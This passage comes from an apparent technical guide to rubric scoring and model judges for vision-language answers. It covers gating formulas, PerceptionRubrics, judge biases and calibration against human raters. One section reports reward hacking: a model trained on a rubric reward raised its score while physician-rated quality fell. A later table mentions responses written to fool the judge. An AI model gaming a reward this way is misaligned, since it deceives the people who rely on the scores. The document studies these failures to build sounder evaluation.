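| C (invented lifeguard) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D (wrong boat count) | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| E (wrong answer) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.5 |

The profile is 80% for K1, 60% for K2, 100% for K3 and 60% for K4.

The plain average weights every criterion equally, so a pass on any one makes up for a failure on any other. E answers the question wrongly but still scores 0.5, because it quotes nothing and its remark about the water is true. A bare "Yes" would score 0.75, because it makes no other claims and so fails only K1. D gets the same score for answering the question correctly but miscounting some boats.

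With weights, an answer can still make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, but some failures lower the score more than others. Here K1 is worth two and a half times as much as K4, and the score for the bare "Yes" drops to 0.5. Under the gate it gets 0, because nothing else in an answer can make up for telling someone that diving is allowed.

Exam designers have the same choice. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* describes compensatory scoring, where a good result in one component offsets a poor one in another, and conjunctive scoring, where candidates must pass every component. Healthcare educators often believe strongly in conjunctive scoring, but compensatory scores tend to be more reliable, plausibly because one unlucky mark can fail a good candidate under conjunctive scoring.

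A profile makes no assumption about trade-offs, but it doesn't rank models unless one of them is at least as good on every criterion. It also hides which failures occur together. For example, it shows that K2 and K4 each have a 60% pass rate, but not that answer C fails both. Adding the share of answers that pass every criterion (40% here) partly fixes this.

### What weights can and can't fix

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of what goes wrong with equal weights. One response correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. The second response scores higher because the rubric has more criteria about style than about facts.

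Yang and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria two at a time, say which matters more, and calculate weights from the results. They tested this on six collections of paired text responses, with the better response in each pair labelled. The weighted score picked the better response 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Directly asking the model for numerical weights changed the result by less than a percentage point in either direction. The gains may be slightly overstated because Yang and colleagues chose two settings separately for each collection.

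*From Structure to Validity* (2026) is less encouraging. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only how they were combined. Neither weighting nor a hierarchical scheme gave consistent gains, and it concludes that a rubric's success depends more on the design of the criteria than on how they are combined. Given either result, an evaluator's time is probably better spent rewriting a bad criterion than fine-tuning its weight.

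For images, Oi and colleagues weight their five criteria by how sure the judge is of each rating. If σ is the spread of the judge's probabilities over the possible ratings, each weight is proportional to

σ^(−2(1 − γ)/γ)

A γ of 1 gives equal weights, and the default of 0.75 gives a criterion more weight when the judge is more certain. With the default, the metric agreed with experts' choice of the best of three texts 73.4% of the time, against 72.6% for the plain average. This gap is so small that a few different choices could account for it. Relying almost entirely on the most confident rating was much worse, at 57.7%.

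However, a judge's confidence in its score on a criterion doesn't measure how important that criterion is. If the judge is certain that C is fluent but unsure whether there is a lifeguard in the photograph, this scheme would shift weight from correctness to fluency.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights can also turn out unequal in practice when a judge gives continuous scores. Suppose a judge typically gives 0.9 for a pass and 0.1 for a failure on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another. It distinguishes passes from failures correctly on both, but the first criterion moves the average four times as much. Yes/no verdicts avoid this imbalance.

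The strongest evidence against averaging comes from training, where a model can learn to exploit the formula. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that prompt.

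In tests on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as the reward moved after a harmless paraphrase. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them, and giving credit only when an answer passed a whole group, recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Averaging is less risky in a benchmark that no developer trains on, because the models haven't adapted to the formula.

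### PerceptionRubrics

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of a gate for image descriptions. The benchmark has 1,038 detailed images, including documents, charts, screenshots, puzzles and street scenes, and 10,718 criteria for judging models' descriptions of them.

To build it, three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8) each described every image, then compared, ranked and rewrote the descriptions for up to two rounds. Wei and colleagues discarded any image if the models didn't all settle on the same description. People checked and corrected the remaining descriptions, which average 770 words. This process saves a lot of human work, but it probably also removes many of the hardest images, since the models would disagree on those.

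Gemini 3 Pro then wrote two kinds of criteria. The 4,053 "must-right" criteria, about four per image, cover facts that any acceptable description should include. They are deliberately general, so a description of a golden retriever only has to mention a dog. The 6,665 "easy-wrong" criteria, about six per image, come from mistakes that other models made when describing the same image. For a photograph of a vegetable display, one criterion requires the description to identify the broccoli in the bottom-left corner, and another forbids any mention of people.

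The must-right criteria form the gate. With r for the verdicts on the must-right criteria and e for the verdicts on the k easy-wrong ones, the score for an image is

G = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ

S = G × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

Twenty-five models scored between 8.37% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 70.07% (Seed-2.0-Lite). The table shows seven of them, with plain averages calculated from the published pass rates for the two kinds of criteria.

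| Model | Must-right criteria passed | Images with all must-right criteria passed | Gated score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 95.6% | 82.9% | 70.1% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.5% | 84.0% | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 79.6% | 60.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 78.2% | 55.2% | 78.4% |
| Seed-1.8 | 91.7% | 73.6% | 54.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.3% | 12.6% | 48.9% |
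| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.0% | 26.2% | 8.4% | 43.7% |

The gate lowers every score and widens the range between models from 45 points under the plain average to 62. It hardly changes their order, as none of the 25 models moves by more than three places. GPT-5.5 is one of two that move three places. It ranks eleventh with the gate and fourteenth without it, because it gets the essential facts right more often than the models ranked near it but misses more of the fine details.

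### Why the gate is so strict

Seed-2.0-Lite passes 95.6% of the must-right criteria but gets all of them right for only 82.9% of the images. Wei and colleagues call this difference the "Reliability Gap" and take it as a sign that models can recognise separate facts but don't perceive consistently.

Most of the gap is simple multiplication. If a model passes each of four essential criteria 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, the chance that it passes all four is

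0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

The same calculation with Seed-2.0-Lite's pass rate and the average of 3.9 must-right criteria per image predicts that the model will meet all of them on 84% of images, close to the actual 82.9%. An error rate of about one in 23 criteria is therefore enough to explain its result. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the calculation predicts 19% and the actual figure is 26%, so its failures cluster on certain images. The gap between the per-criterion pass rate and the share of images with every criterion met is still useful to report, since someone who needs every essential fact cares about the lower number.

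Because of this multiplication, a gated score also depends on the number of essential criteria. Wei and colleagues' prompts specify three to five per image. A model that passes each criterion 95% of the time would pass 86% of gates with three criteria but only 77% of those with five. Gated scores from different benchmarks, or from different types of image within one benchmark, therefore aren't directly comparable unless the gates have about the same number of criteria.

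Judge errors multiply in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria in perfect answers. The chance that it passes all four essential criteria is 0.97⁴, or 0.885, so about 11% of perfect answers score zero. Under a plain average, the same judge would lower a perfect model's score by only 3 points.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a judge they had trained for vision-language tasks. The judge matched the reference labels on 95.0% of individual criteria. Each response had about three criteria, and the judge got all of them right for only 87.3% of responses. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be 85%.

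### How well PerceptionRubrics holds up

Wei and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by having GPT-5.5 also score three of the models. GPT-OSS-120B gave scores about 6 points lower, but both judges ranked the models in the same order. This was a fairly easy test, since the three models (Seed-2.0-Lite, Kimi-K2.6 and Step3-VL-10B) are at least 15 points apart on the main results. The matching order is weak evidence that close rankings are reliable, such as Seed-2.0-Lite's lead of 0.19 points over Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is equivalent to about two images.

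The 6-point gap could arise even if the judges rarely disagree. For a model scoring around 70%, the stricter judge would need to fail just under 2% of the criteria that the other passes, and the gate would magnify that difference to 6 points.

The benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.916 with Vision Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' responses. This was higher than for two older captioning benchmarks, and the rankings matched exactly. But the comparison included only five models, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.99. GPT-4o also has a large influence on the correlation because its gated score is 12.6%, while the other four are between 42% and 61%. The matching rankings are better evidence that the benchmark tracks something people care about, since two rankings of five models would match by chance only once in 120 times.

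Neither result shows that the gate itself is an improvement, although Wei and colleagues say that it strengthens agreement with human preferences. The plain average ranks the same five models in the same order. A useful test would compare models that the two formulas rank differently, such as GPT-5.5 and Seed-1.8.

A more serious limitation is that the judge receives only the description and the criteria, so, as with GAMUT's rubrics, it doesn't penalize an invented detail that no criterion covers. C would lose points for the lifeguard only if another model had already made a similar mistake and Gemini had written a criterion about it.

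Description length did not correlate significantly with score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and correlated only weakly (0.17) for Kimi-K2.6. This is mildly reassuring, because scoring that doesn't penalize extra claims might favor longer descriptions. However, models probably write more about crowded images, which are also harder to describe correctly, and this could hide an advantage for length.

### Softer gates

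A gate doesn't have to remove all credit. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, started from a strict gate and replaced it with

S = max(0, c − 0.3 × (1 − a))

where c is the average score on the critical criteria and a is the average on the others. Failing every non-critical criterion costs at most 0.3, while partial success on the critical ones still earns something. For the pier, D gets 0.85, C gets 0.35 and E gets 0. But the bare "Yes" gets 0.5, because it passes one of the two essential criteria. That may be reasonable for an agent that has finished half of an editing job, but half of a safety warning isn't worth much.

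Yu and colleagues instead let their judge give half credit on criteria that need interpretation, and an answer can pass the gate with one essential criterion only partly met. The score is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets more than one. Otherwise, the score is the weighted sum of all criteria, including the essential ones. With equal weights, D would score 0.75 instead of the 0.5 it gets under Wei and colleagues' formula, which uses the essential criteria only as a gate.

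*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) offers a quick way to compare such formulas before scoring any answers, by calculating the largest share of the score a response can keep after failing one core criterion and passing everything else. For the pier rubric, that share is 0.75 with the plain average, 0.8 with the weights above, 0.5 with the *PPT-Eval* formula and 0 with the strict gate. The weighted average is the most lenient here because it gives K2 a weight of only 0.2, which is hard to justify if K2 is essential.

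### Choosing a formula

A gate suits tasks where one failure makes the rest of the answer worthless or dangerous. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses one for a manufacturing task, where a cutting-tool program must pass a collision check before it earns any credit for the shape of the part. Other tasks in the benchmark use weighted sums or plain averages, so an evaluator doesn't need one formula for every question.

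The list of essential criteria should be short, and the judge should be very reliable on them. With two essential criteria, as in the pier rubric, a judge that wrongly fails 3% of criteria gives a score of zero to about 6% of perfect answers instead of 11%.

If the claim is that people can trust the whole response, K4 belongs in the gate too, and D scores 0. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts every criterion in the gate, so a response succeeds only if it passes all of them. In its 102 tasks, models learn a rule or procedure from images and apply it to a new case. The best model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, passed 76.6% of the criteria but completed only 26.5% of the tasks.

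Reporting both the share of criteria passed and the number of tasks completed is useful because neither determines the other. On the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus each passed 67.6% of the criteria, but Gemini completed 16 tasks and Qwen completed 21. Qwen's failures must have been concentrated in fewer tasks, leaving more tasks with no failures.

Averages suit criteria of similar importance, where each additional pass makes the answer a little more useful. For example, when someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, there is no benefit to scoring an answer zero because it missed one dish. Averages also work better for tracking gradual progress. A model that goes from passing one of four essential criteria to passing three has improved a lot, but its gated score is still zero.

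The profile is most useful when readers want different things from a model. GPT-5.4 comes ninth on *PerceptionRubrics* overall but first on screenshots and other interfaces, where it scores 62.6% against the overall leader's 59.1%. That difference matters to someone choosing a model to operate software. Publishing the verdict on every criterion lets readers apply whichever formula fits their purpose. When two reasonable formulas rank two models differently, as the gate and the plain average do with GPT-5.5 and Seed-1.8, reporting both results is more honest than picking one.

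## Choosing the judge and what it is shown

Every scoring formula relies on correct verdicts on the individual criteria. Under the pier rubric, C loses credit for the invented lifeguard only if the judge fails it on K2 (any reason given is the sign) or K4 (nothing false or invented). A judge without the photograph may not have enough information to fail C on either criterion. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the judge gets the image, whether it gets a reference answer, whether it scores one answer at a time or compares two, and whether it gives one overall score or a separate score for each dimension.

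### What a judge can catch in C and D

A text-only judge receives only what someone has written about the photograph. If that is just the reference "no", as it is for the equivalence judges used for match rules, the judge can't separate C and D from A. If the evaluator adds the note "The sign is the only evidence about diving. There are three boats," the judge can fail C on K2 and D on K4. It still can't determine whether there is a lifeguard, because the note doesn't mention one. The evaluator could instruct it to treat anything missing from the note as absent from the photograph, but then it would count E's true remark that the water looks deep as an invention.

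A judge that sees the image can look for the lifeguard and count the boats even if no written description mentions them. But if it miscounts the boats, it may pass D and fail an answer that correctly says three.

Guo and colleagues withhold the images and videos from the judge of their Sixth Sense benchmark, so that it doesn't reopen questions of perception that people have already settled. That makes sense for their questions, because Claude Opus 5, the judge, passed only 30.5% of the tasks when it took the test itself, while people passed 93.1%. When the team regraded five models with text-only judges from three companies, each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of the 3,780 criteria. But this agreement doesn't measure how the judges handle invented details that neither the rubric nor the reference answer covers.

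Comparing two answers makes part of the job easier, because given A and C, the judge only has to notice that C is worse. But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. Given C and D, a good judge would pick D, which still has the wrong number of boats. Comparisons can rank models, but they can't support a claim such as "40% of the answers are accurate throughout". They also require more judgments per question. Comparing every pair of 25 models in both orders takes 25 × 24 = 600, while scoring each answer once takes 25.

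Early evidence favoured having judges compare answers rather than score them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for judges that see the image. Excluding ties, GPT-4V agreed with people on 77% of comparisons, but its scores on a scale from 1 to 5 had a correlation of only 0.49 with human scores. Another judge, Gemini, gave most answers about 4 and seldom gave a 1 or a 2. Such a judge might well give both A and C a 4.

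### Planted errors in FOCUS

A planted error is a known mistake put into a good answer to see whether the judge lowers the answer's score. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors to build FOCUS, a benchmark of more than 4,000 altered outputs. Some are texts about images and the rest are images generated from text prompts.

For the text half, they took 600 questions with images from seven existing benchmarks, had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them, and reviewed the answers by hand. Gemini then rewrote the answers to introduce particular kinds of error. Annotators checked each rewrite and separated real errors from harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that should not be penalized. This left 1,253 texts with errors and 473 with harmless edits. The errors include 83 invented details, like the lifeguard in C, and 86 wrong numbers, like the fourth boat in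 D. The image half has 1,844 outputs with errors and 519 with harmless edits.

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Each judge worked in three set-ups, and a "miss" means something different in each:

- **Single scoring:** The judge scores the original and the altered answer separately. It misses the error if the score stays the same. If it scores several dimensions, such as visual grounding and completeness, it misses only if every relevant score stays the same.
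- **Comparison:** The judge receives both answers, in both orders. It misses if it doesn't choose the original alone.
- **Scoring with a reference:** The judge receives the original as a reference. It misses if it gives the altered answer a perfect score.

The ranges below run from the best of the four judges to the worst.

| Set-up | Errors missed in texts | Errors missed in generated images |
|---|---|---|
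| Single score, no further guidance | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Single score with a generic rubric | 37–48% | 46–56% |
| Separate dimensions | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Separate dimensions, each with a rubric | 25–38% | 32–48% |
| Comparison, no further guidance | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Comparison by dimensions | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| Scoring with a reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |

On the texts, all four judges missed slightly more errors with a generic rubric than without one. This suggests that adding a general description of good and bad answers to the prompt achieves little. FOCUS didn't test yes/no criteria written for each question, so the result isn't evidence against rubrics like the one for the pier.

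Khan and colleagues conclude that comparison by dimensions is the most reliable set-up. It had better results, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the set-ups define a miss differently. Taking off a point for an irrelevant reason counts as detecting the error when the judge scores with a reference, but not necessarily when it makes a comparison.

Comparison and reference scoring were also unusually easy here because the two texts differed only in the edit. When Khan and colleagues made reference scoring harder by generating new references with different wording, Gemini's miss rate on texts rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. Answers written by two different models would differ much more than these reworded texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best in the comparisons by dimensions, may also have had an advantage because it had written both the original answers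 and the errors.

Some judges named an error in their explanation and still didn't lower the score. Khan and colleagues found this by having another model read the Gemini judge's explanations. This happened more often with single scoring than with comparison. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, so in most of the misses the explanation didn't mention the error either. Separate verdicts should help in the cases where the explanation does mention the error. A judge can write "there is no lifeguard" and still give C a 4 out of 5 for overall quality, but passing C on K4 would openly contradict that explanation.

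Giving the judge more time to reason wasn't a dependable remedy. It helped with single scoring of texts, but generally made comparisons worse.

### Harmless edits change scores too

A judge could get a miss rate of zero by changing its score after every edit, even harmless ones. The FOCUS results for texts show that this is a real problem. The table gives the share of edits after which the score changed.

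| Judge | Single score: real errors | Single score: harmless edits | Dimensions: real errors | Dimensions: harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.4% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 57.5% |

Suppose that half of a set of edits are real errors. When Claude's single score changes, the chance that the edit was a real error is

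58.4 / (58.4 + 56.9) = 51%

which is barely better than a coin toss. For Gemini it is 54%.

Scoring by dimensions made all four judges more likely to change their scores when an answer was edited, but no better at telling real errors from harmless edits. The share of real errors that changed GPT-5.4's scores rose by 16 percentage points, and the share of harmless edits that did so rose by 19. This must be partly because a judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one.

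These figures count any change in score, regardless of size or direction. A judge that lowers its score by two points after a real error but moves it up or down by one after a paraphrase would be much more useful than the table suggests. An evaluator who runs this test should therefore report the average change for each kind of edit. Scoring the same unaltered answers twice would show how much of the movement is noise.

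Comparison is worse at recognising harmless edits. Two equally good answers should tie, but when the judges compared answers by dimensions, they called a tie on at most 12–22% of the harmless pairs. Gemini picked a winner in at least 87% of them, about as often as it picked the original over an answer with a real error (88%). Over a large benchmark, these picks roughly cancel out if they are random, but not if the judge consistently prefers one style of answer.

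### The preference for fuller answers

Judges that see the image do prefer more informative answers, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) calls informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, by adding facts, explanations or examples. In one of the paper's cases, the question asks for the name of a park, but the photograph doesn't show the name. One answer points this out, while the other makes up a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the made-up name, although the same model correctly answers that the name can't be determined when asked the question directly.

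To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues used pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4o, without the image, decided which answer in each pair was more informative. They then calculated

informativeness bias = accuracy when the fuller answer is better − accuracy when it is worse

On the benchmark from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the fuller answer, but on only 26.3% of the pairs where they didn't, which is far worse than guessing. The difference between these two rates, 59 points, measures its bias toward fuller answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 41 points.

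This doesn't show in GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66.5% because people preferred the fuller answer in about 68% of the pairs. A rule that always picked the fuller answer, without looking at any image, would therefore have beaten GPT-4o. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Removing the images from the original benchmark lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point.

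Fuller answers are usually longer, but length explains only part of the bias. GPT-4o's bias was still 45 points among pairs of nearly equal length, so telling a judge to ignore length won't solve the problem. In the pier example, a judge with this bias would tend to prefer C to B ("Diving is prohibited here") because C gives a reason, even though the reason is invented.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

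Zou and colleagues propose a method called BIRCH, which makes the judge check the details before it chooses:

1. The judge compares each answer with the image, corrects the errors and removes unsupported claims, with explanations.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

For B and C, the anchor might be "Diving is prohibited. A sign says NO DIVING, and there is no lifeguard or flag." B agrees with this and C contradicts it. A reference written in advance would probably not mention a lifeguard, but the anchor does because it starts from what the answers claim.

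Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the judge answers the question itself and uses its answer as the reference. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Method | All pairs | Fuller answer better | Fuller answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| Corrected anchor | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

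The judge's own answer made it reject true details that the reference left out, the same problem that E's remark about deep water would cause. The anchor avoids this because it keeps the details that pass checking. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, the anchor raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points, with the smallest gains mostly for judges that were weak at interpreting images. It also roughly doubled the time per comparison, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for one small model.

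The anchor reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When the fuller answer was the worse one, GPT-4o still chose it more than half the time. The judge can leave a false claim in the anchor, and Zou and colleagues found cases where the judge chose the wrong answer even with an accurate anchor. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and open models of similar age or older, so the bias may be smaller in current judges. An evaluator can check this by testing the judge on pairs in which the shorter, plainer answer is correct.

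### Persuasive explanations

An explanation can also make a judge accept a false claim. In *Med-StepBench*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) showed models cancer scans (combined PET and CT images) and asked whether each accompanying statement, either true or deliberately false, fitted the scan. In one experiment, some statements came with a plausible rationale written by either a language model or a clinician. The table shows the share of false statements that each model caught.

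| Model | No rationale | Model-written rationale | Clinician's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |

The clinicians' rationales cut the Gemini models' detection rates by about 20 points, while the model-written ones did not lower them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' text was more persuasive because it reads like a real medical report. Med-Flamingo, an older medical model, was the exception and did far worse with the model-written rationales.

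The high rates without a rationale aren't as good as they look, because only about half of the statements that the Gemini models marked false were false. The clinicians' rationales didn't fix this, since the share of rejections that were correct also fell slightly.

Answers from vision-language models often include persuasive explanations. A judge that reads all of C sees the lifeguard as part of an argument for a correct conclusion. Splitting the answer into separate claims, as FaithScore does, lets the judge check "there is a lifeguard" on its own. This should make the judge harder to persuade, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test it.

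### Inattentive, or unable to see the detail?

If an image-seeing judge passes D, it may have ignored the photograph, or it may have looked and miscounted. One way to investigate is to keep D's text the same and edit the photograph to add a fourth boat. D's claim is now true, so a judge that uses the image should give it a better verdict than before. Let

V = (share of verdicts that change when an edit makes the claim true) − (share that change after a harmless edit)

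A judge that ignores the image has a V of 0, and a perfect one has a V of 1. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, show that a low V is ambiguous. The verdict may stay the same because the judge doesn't use images, or because it uses them but didn't notice the added boat. They call this the perceptibility confound.

Their remedy is a second test on the unedited photograph. The judge scores a correct text and the same text with a planted visual error, and the detection rate is the share of pairs in which the correct text scores higher. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image can't prefer the correct one more than half the time. A detection rate clearly above 50% therefore shows that the judge uses the image, however low V is.

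Together, the two tests also show how often the judge can read a detail in the original image but not in the edited one. Under some assumptions, mainly that the verdict depends on a single visual detail with more than two possible values,

missed edits = detection rate − V − (share of verdicts that change after a harmless edit)

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges in the study, had an average detection rate of 0.87 and an average V of 0.70. Of the 0.17 difference, 0.14 comes from missed edits and 0.03 from verdicts that changed after harmless edits.

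The study tested the nine judges on four datasets. In six of the 36 judge-dataset combinations, V was below 0.20 but the detection rate was above 50%. An evaluator who relied on V alone might have rejected these judges as inattentive. In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the planted error in all 22 science questions but had a V of 0. The mismatch on that dataset arose partly because scores changed without crossing the pass mark. Detection rates only slightly above 50% are weaker evidence, because some judges reached up to 64% on these small datasets without any image.

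Blanking the image is a poor substitute for either test because the four commercial judges in the main comparison reacted partly to whether there was an image at all. They changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but 57% when it was the wrong image.

A detection rate near 50% doesn't show whether the judge is inattentive or can't make out the detail. Either way, a judge that can't distinguish three boats from four shouldn't decide whether D passes. A good result isn't enough to choose a judge either, since Khanbayov and Kurban found that neither measure predicted how often a judge picked a visually wrong answer from a set of candidates.

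### Sending some criteria to code

A rubric can use different judges for different criteria. Yu and colleagues built their training method, RLR³, on this idea. When someone writes a criterion, they label whether code can check it.

If code can check a criterion, a language model first extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time, a number or a list. The model receives the question, the response, the criterion and the type of value to look for. It doesn't receive the expected value, because it might copy that instead of reading the response. A program then compares the extracted value with the expected one. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data were checked this way.

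The rest go to a text-only judge, which receives the question, the response, the criterion and a written reference. Yu and colleagues withhold the image because the judge might use it to work out the right answer and then credit the response for something that isn't in it.

They also stop evaluators from treating a model's judgment as a value taken from the response. Suppose a criterion covers both a man's clothing and which side of a bicycle he is on. A model could answer "true" or "false", and code could compare that answer with "true", but the model would have made the whole decision. The code should check something the response contains.

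A test of the design used 1,000 deliberately bad responses of four kinds to measure how often the system gave undeserved credit. The table omits irrelevant responses, for which the rate was never above about 2%.

| Set-up | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Expected values visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
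| No code | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% in every set-up, so these choices would make little difference to most benchmark scores. They matter more when the scores are used as training rewards.

The test didn't cover invented details like C's lifeguard. A text-only judge will miss them unless a criterion or the reference rules them out, so K4 needs a judge that can see the image. The danger that worried Yu and colleagues is smaller for K4 because it covers only whether the claims in the response are true and gives no credit for stating the right answer.

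In the pier rubric, code can handle K3 by comparing the words an answer quotes with NO DIVING. It can't easily handle K1, because B contains no "yes" or "no" to extract, so K1 and K2 go to a text-only judge. The same approach works for most rubrics:

| What to check | Judge | What to show it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer in free wording (K1) | Text-only model | Question, response and reference answer | Repeats any mistake in the reference |
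| A quoted word, number or time (K3) | Model that extracts the value, then code | Question, response and type of value, but not the expected value | The model may extract the wrong value |
| An expected fact or reason (K2) | Text-only model | Question, response, criterion and written reference | Misses anything nobody wrote down |
| False or invented details (K4) | Image-seeing model | Image and one claim at a time | May misread the image |
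| Which of two answers is better | Image-seeing model, by dimensions and in both orders | Image, both answers and a corrected anchor | May favour the fuller answer, and rarely recognises a tie |
| A detail on which the judge's detection rate is near 50% | Person | Image and claim | Cost |

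## Checking the judge against human raters

Planted errors show whether a judge notices mistakes that someone chose in advance. To find out how it handles the mistakes models actually make, the evaluator has to compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on real answers:

1. Draw a sample that includes enough faulty answers.
2. Have at least two people judge every criterion for each answer, with the image in front of them and without seeing the judge's verdicts.
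3. Measure how far the people agree with each other on each criterion.
4. Settle their disagreements, then measure how far the judge agrees with the result, again criterion by criterion.
5. Run the judge again on the same answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that model judges of text gave inconsistent scores across repeated runs, and a judge that contradicts itself can't agree reliably with anyone else.

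Faulty answers are often rare, so people may check a larger share of the answers the judge failed than of those it passed. The misses they find then need to be scaled up to estimate how many faulty answers the judge catches. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 200 answers for hallucinations, and people check all 20 but only 36 of the 180 it passed. They find hallucinations in ten answers from the first group and two from the second. Each of the 36 stands for five passed answers, so the two misses stand for about ten, and the judge caught about half of the hallucinated answers rather than 10 out of 12.

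Even if people check all 200 answers and find 20 with hallucinations, and the judge caught 10 of those, its 50% catch rate is a rough estimate. The true rate could easily be as low as 30% or as high as 70%. With 100 hallucinated answers, the range would narrow to about 40–60%.

Agreement between human raters shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. The physicians who graded GPT-4V's image descriptions reached a kappa of only 0.47 with each other, so a judge that reached 0.47 with one of them would match the agreement between physicians. Low agreement between raters may also mean that the criterion is unclear, in which case rewriting it will help more than changing the judge.

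Answers used to design the judge shouldn't count in the final check. That includes any labelled examples in its prompt, such as the six that Soi and colleagues put in each of their judge prompts.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

If people check all 200 answers in the example, the results might be:

| | Judge flags a hallucination | Judge passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| People find a hallucination | 10 | 10 |
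| People find none | 10 | 170 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the people give the same verdict, here (10 + 170) / 200 = 90%. The judge still missed half the hallucinations, and a judge that passed every answer would also reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

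The human raters and the judge each flag 10% of the answers. If they did so independently, they would both flag 1% and both pass 81%, for an expected agreement of 82%. The observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The judge that passes everything has an expected agreement of 90%, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa identifies the useless judge, but the other judge's kappa of 0.44 doesn't show which kind of error that judge makes. Kappa also depends on how common the faults are. If only 1% of answers contained hallucinations, a judge with the same error rates would have a kappa of about 0.13. Kappas from two benchmarks, or from two criteria in one rubric, are therefore comparable only if the faults are about equally common.

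Reporting the judge's success on good and bad answers separately is more informative. *OSReward* (2026) does this for judges of AI agents that operate computers. The judge in the example passes 94% of the faithful answers and catches 50% of the unfaithful ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 72%. The judge that passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### Correcting a reported rate

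Once the evaluator knows both error rates, they can correct the judge's overall pass rate. Let a be the share of faithful answers that the judge passes, b the share of unfaithful answers that it passes, and t the true share of faithful answers. The judge will report a pass rate of

p = a × t + b × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (p − b) / (a − b)

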